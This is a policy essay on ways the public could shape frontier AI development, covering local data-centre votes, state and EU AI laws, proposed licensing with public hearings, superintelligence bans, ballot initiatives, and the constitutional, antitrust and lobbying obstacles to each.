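Control of data centre sites through local votes could give the public leverage over AI development as a whole. Companies need somewhere to run the chips that train their models, so a shortage of sites would affect how much they can spend and how fast they can move. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* treats these votes as a growing risk to AI developers' investment plans. But the leverage would work only if many places refused at once and the companies had nowhere else to build.

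The group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote on amending Ohio's constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group had collected about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000 valid ones. A statewide ban would close off more land than a local one, in one of the country's fastest-growing data-centre markets, but developers could still build in other states or abroad.

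Towns can also bargain by threatening to refuse a project. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises benefits such as jobs, money or limits on noise in return for local support. These agreements are contracts, so the parties can enforce them in court. In theory, a city could demand a promise that nobody would use the site to train a model that automates AI research. But many developers are landlords who do not control what their tenants train, and a small city would struggle to check whether the promise was being kept. Residents may also prefer money. In McCracken County, Kentucky, a candidate for the county's top office supported a large project on federal land but wanted more for the neighbouring city, and called for a benefit agreement. He lost by about 12,000 votes to 7,600.

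Industry leaders object that towns that veto data centres ignore wider benefits, including construction jobs, tax revenue and national competitiveness. A patient elsewhere who might benefit from a medical model has no vote in Ottawa. This is a fair criticism of letting one town decide for everybody. But its residents live with the noise and water use while much of the profit goes elsewhere, so they have a strong claim to refuse or ask for compensation.

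Local vetoes can be unfair to other towns too. If well-organised residents keep a data centre out, the developer may move it to a place where people have less time or money to resist. The news organisation Capital B reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour. A state legislature could decide where in the state data centres should go, which no town can do by itself.

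## What legislation can require and what limits it

A town can refuse a data centre, but a legislature can also regulate the model a company trains there. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to manage certain risks and report on them, but these laws leave companies almost entirely free to choose what to build.

### What the law now requires

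The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

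The Act also bans a few practices, such as giving people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment. These bans limit what a product may be for, but hardly affect a company training a general model. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. If the imagined company built its model to automate AI research and let only its own staff use it, the company could argue that the Act did not apply.

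California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on each new model they release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The framework must also cover models used inside the company. Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

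New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

California's law comes closest to regulating upstream decisions, because it requires a large developer to explain how it weighs catastrophic risk before using a model extensively in-house. But the company still makes the decision, and it does not have to explain why it wanted the model.

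In June 2026 the US government used an older power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both (Masnick, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called it embarrassing that officials had to resort to an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). His bill would make companies report incidents and prepare responses ranging from a slowdown to a complete shutdown.

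### Federal attempts to override the states

A 2025 Senate draft would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years, CryptoSlate reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to write its AI policy into statute, according to Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026), but Congress has not done so.

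The main bipartisan bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would override some state laws, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. It would require the largest developers to hire private assessors, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether each company's safety framework is adequate, including for models used in-house. Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models instead.

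Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that they will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted in favour, an AI bill would need only four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

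### Three plans from autumn 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each company promised controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

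The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that, under the text, the steps might later become law.

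Dario Amodei asked for much more on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block training as well as release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
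- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- A qualified agency would hold back models that passed set levels of capability until safety and security had caught up.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

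| Plan | Who would decide | Who speaks for the public |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company, advised by its auditor | The president, who signed it but gained no power under it |
| Amodei's outline | A federal agency | Elected officials, who would write the law and choose the agency's leaders |
| OpenAI's limits | Not settled | "Society", by no stated method |

OpenAI and Anthropic already disagreed in June about the government's role. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan let the government block or reverse one.

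OpenAI's Sam Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But OpenAI has already made one of the decisions that bear most directly on this by choosing to build an automated AI researcher, which *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, lists among the company's main goals. Nobody outside the company chose that project, though limits on capability might eventually constrain it.

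Amodei's proposed power to block models would reach upstream decisions, and his proposed waiting period would directly affect the pace of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

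That is a good reason to give the public a formal role, for example through a citizens' assembly that decides how much risk is acceptable. Amodei's outline leaves that decision to the agency.

### A licence that requires a public hearing

A statute could require developers to have a licence for certain training runs, and require the licensing agency to hold a public hearing and answer the objections raised there. American courts already review agency decisions of this kind, and can set them aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to explain its decision.

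Residents of New York's Hudson Valley used a similar right in 1965. A federal commission had licensed the utility Consolidated Edison to build a power plant at Storm King Mountain. In *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Commission*, an appeals court set the licence aside because the commission had not properly considered alternatives or the damage to the landscape. The commission held more hearings and granted the licence again in 1970, and the court upheld it. The company gave up the project in 1980 after years of further opposition. The right to a proper answer from the commission gave residents delay and bargaining power, but no right to refuse the plant.

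Suppose Congress required a licence for any training run costing more than $1 billion, and told the licensing agency to consider safety, effects on employment and the public benefit of the model's purpose. The imagined company's application to train its research model might go as follows.

1. **Day 0.** The company files its reasons for building the model, its spending plan and its safety measures. Trade secrets go into a confidential annex.
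2. **Day 20.** The agency publishes the rest and invites comments for 60 days. A programmers' union writes that the model will cost its members their jobs. Security researchers doubt that the company can contain it, and a patients' group asks why the chips could not go to a medical model.
3. **Day 100.** At the hearing, the agency's staff and the objectors question the company's engineers. Experts sworn to secrecy examine the annex in private.
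4. **Day 160.** The agency grants the licence on condition that outside evaluators can stop the run. It answers the security researchers at length but dismisses the union's objection in one sentence as speculative.
5. **Day 190.** The union asks a federal appeals court to set the licence aside and to suspend it in the meantime.
6. **Around day 500.** The court rules.

The union has a good chance on the merits, because Congress told the agency to consider employment and the agency barely did so. The court would probably send the decision back to the agency, which could then study the job losses, conclude that the benefits outweigh them, and license the run again. If the statute had mentioned only safety, the union would probably have lost, so the factors it lists largely determine which public concerns count.

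The union would also need standing to sue. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who face a concrete harm that the decision would probably cause and that a ruling could relieve. Programmers who expect to lose their jobs to a model that does not yet exist might fail that test, and the patients' group would have even more trouble meeting it. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't remove this constitutional requirement. It could instead let a state attorney general or a public advocate bring the case, though that official would need standing too.

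If the court refused to suspend the licence, the company could finish training long before day 500, and its staff might already be using the model when the judges ruled. A statute could prevent this by delaying the start of training until the court had ruled and setting the judges a short deadline.

Cohen and Suzor note that groups contesting company decisions often lack money and technical expertise, so the agency might also need to pay for the objectors' experts. A hearing at which only the company could afford a safety specialist would give the public little real say. But a thorough process would burden smaller developers. Amuse on X warns that a shortage of assessors and long waits could limit who gets to compete.

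### A ban that the public has to lift

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a stronger rule: a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not define buy-in or specify who would measure it, so a legislature would have to do both.

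Oregon has had a law of this form since 1980, when voters barred any new nuclear power station until the country had a permanent site for nuclear waste and the state's voters had approved the station. Developers have built none there since. The rule puts the burden on the developer because the ban stays in place if nobody acts. It also prevents officials from approving a station over the public's objections, as a licensing agency otherwise could.

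The federal government holds no national referendums, so Congress would have to design a consent procedure or vote on the question itself. It may be able to make a federal rule depend on a vote. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld compulsory tobacco inspections that could begin only if two-thirds of the growers voting approved. A vote by the whole electorate would be a new use of that idea, and a later Congress could still repeal the rule without another referendum.

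Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill is stricter than the Statement, which leaves the public a way to approve such AI.

Any ban also has to define what it forbids before the model exists. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore build something dangerous without breaking the ban. A ban based on training cost or computing power is easier to enforce, but companies can evade it by using more efficient methods.

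### State ballot initiatives

About half of American states let citizens propose laws or constitutional amendments by petition and put them to a statewide vote. In California, a proposed statute needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November 2026 ballot. If voters pass one, the legislature can't amend or repeal it without their consent unless the initiative allows that. This would protect a licensing system much more strongly than an ordinary statute would.

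Voters can also affect how companies make things in other states. In 2018 Californians banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork they eat comes from elsewhere, and producers argued that California was regulating farms outside its borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected their challenge. An initiative could similarly ban the sale in California of any model trained without a public licence, even one trained in Texas, unless Congress overrode the state.

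California campaigners proposed AI ballot initiatives in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed rival measures on chatbots used by children, then combined them in January 2026. Another proposal would have created a board to review nonprofit conversions such as OpenAI's. None of these measures would have let the public decide which models companies train, and no state appears to have voted in those two years on a measure that would.

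A well-funded company can also use a ballot initiative. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating their drivers as independent contractors. It won nearly 59 per cent of the vote and overrode a law the legislature had passed the year before.

### Free speech

Developers would probably argue that a licensing law violates their free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts. It did not decide whether the laws were valid or how the principle applies to decisions that an AI system makes. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that such decisions might deserve less protection if no person had chosen the message. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida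 declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

A law that tells a developer which opinions its model must express would be highly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A binding model constitution written by a citizens' panel could face the same challenge, at least on political subjects. A limit on large training runs that applied regardless of what the model was meant to say would be easier to defend as a rule about a dangerous activity. The First Amendment may therefore leave more room for a public say over some upstream decisions, such as the size of training runs, than over a model's behaviour.

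This advantage would shrink if the agency had broad discretion to judge purposes. Courts distrust licensing systems that let officials refuse permission for speech under vague standards, because officials can use them to punish views they dislike. A test such as "in the public interest" would invite a challenge on those grounds, while a specific rule about models that can automate AI research would have a better chance of surviving one. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international agreement would import foreign speech restrictions, but a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

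### Giving public power to private people

Congress is also limited in whom it can let make the binding decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because private people were regulating their own competitors. If a law let AI companies jointly set limits that bound a rival, the rival would have the same complaint.

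Private bodies can advise or propose rules if a government agency makes the final decision. The Supreme Court accepted such arrangements for coal prices in 1940 and for a telephone subsidy fund in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed assessors would be easier to defend in court if the Commerce Department could review their verdicts than if one private firm could stop a model on its own.

A citizens' panel chosen by lot would have no competing business, so it fits the facts of *Carter* less well. But the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint people who hold continuing offices with significant federal authority, so a lottery could not fill those offices. Congress could let the panel advise an agency and require the agency to give reasons for disagreeing, but the panel's decision would not be binding. A state could more easily give such a panel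 a veto, because the appointment rule does not apply to state offices.

### Antitrust

Companies risk breaking competition law if they agree to slow AI development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The plaintiffs would have to show an actual agreement, since competitors are allowed to hold the same opinion. The companies can also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, because the Supreme Court protected joint lobbying in 1961.

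A private deal on OpenAI's proposed capability limits would be more exposed to antitrust challenge, because rivals would be agreeing to restrict their products. A safety justification might not protect the deal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures, holding that Congress, not the association, had to decide whether competition was too dangerous. A statute that sets the limit itself largely avoids this problem, because each company would be obeying the law. Antitrust law thus gives companies that want a common limit a reason to ask a legislature for it.

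### Lobbying and moving abroad

The companies most affected by a law usually have the most influence over its wording. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would put evaluators with close ties to Anthropic in charge of its competitors. The article's more personal claims are a poor guide to policy, but its concern about evaluators has some basis because few people outside the industry understand frontier models. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by barring evaluators with recent financial ties to a developer.

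Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares today's debate with meat inspection in 1906, when the large Chicago packers supported federal inspection but made sure the taxpayer paid for it. The comparison is a better argument for being suspicious of the regulatory details an industry favours than for having no inspectors.

Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has opposed strict state regulation and targeted a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Such pressure can shape a statute before the agency it creates exists, and the agency's public hearings can do little about it afterward.

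Developers can also threaten to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a less strict bill, SB 53, became law the following year. Moving a frontier company abroad would be much harder than moving a small software firm, because it would need enormous data centres, staff and a government willing to let it buy advanced chips. A law that applies to sales, as the EU's does, also removes much of the reason to move.

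But a company doesn't have to sell a model that automates AI research. The imagined company could train and use that model abroad, then sell at home only the later models that the first one helped design. To close that gap, a statute would have to cover sales of any model developed with an unlicensed one, and inspectors would need records from a foreign laboratory.

An American licensing law would not cover Chinese developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. It would include verification because neither side trusts the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions before any such agreement. Lifland thinks the lead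 is far too short to make the risks very small, and that the United States should pause first and then try to negotiate.
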